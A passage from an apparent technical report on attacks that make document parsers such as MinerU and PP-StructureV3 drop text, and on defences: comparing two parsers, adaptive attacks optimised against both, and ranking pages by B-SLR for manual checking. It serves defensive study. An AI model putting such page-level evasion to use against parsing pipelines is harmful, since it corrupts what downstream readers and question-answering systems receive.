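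Marks that don't depend on a particular model are harder to catch by comparing two parsers' output, because both parsers may lose the same text. In the experiment with thin structural marks, 13.7 per cent of the answers disappeared from MinerU's text and 12.2 per cent from PP-StructureV3's, on the same pages. These figures don't show how often both parsers lost the same answer, which a comparison would miss. Both would have lost only 1.7 per cent of the answers if the losses were independent, but 12.2 per cent if the losses overlapped as much as possible, in which case a comparison would reveal almost none of them.

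When comparing text from different parsers, matching paragraphs first and then comparing their order would give fewer false alarms than edit distance, which is very sensitive to column order. But parsers disagree even on clean pages, especially about tables and captions, and a disagreement doesn't show which output is right.

An adaptive attacker could optimise one page against both parsers. Ye and colleagues have optimised a background texture against three text detectors at once. Attacking two complete parsers this way should be harder, particularly if one is a closed commercial service, but no one has published a test of how much harder.

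### Choosing pages for a person to check

A person can read an attacked page, so manual checking is a reliable defence if there are few enough pages to check. Chen and colleagues tested a way to choose those pages in ProSA, their audit of MinerU and PP-StructureV3. They ranked pages by B-SLR, the share of regions lost after a perturbation, and restored the worst 10 per cent.

Restoring the tenth of the pages that B-SLR picked out recovered 35 per cent of the lost answer accuracy for MinerU and 65 per cent for PP-StructureV3. Restoring a random tenth would recover about 10 per cent on average. The damage was therefore concentrated on a minority of pages, and B-SLR was fairly good at finding them. A person would have to check about 35 of the 349 pages in the question-answering test.

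How much a small manual check would help depends on the parser. For MinerU, almost two-thirds of the lost accuracy lay outside the worst tenth, so such a check would leave most of the damage uncorrected.

B-SLR compares the damaged output with the parser's output on the clean page. A developer testing a parser and a publisher who added the marks both have the clean page. A company might have it if it kept its draft of a contract that the other side sent back. Someone who receives a hostile document from a stranger doesn't have it, so they can't calculate the score.

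The recipient could use a second parser's output in place of the clean output and rank pages by how many regions fail to match. The ranking would reflect ordinary disagreements between the parsers as well as attacks, and it would not count any region that both had lost.
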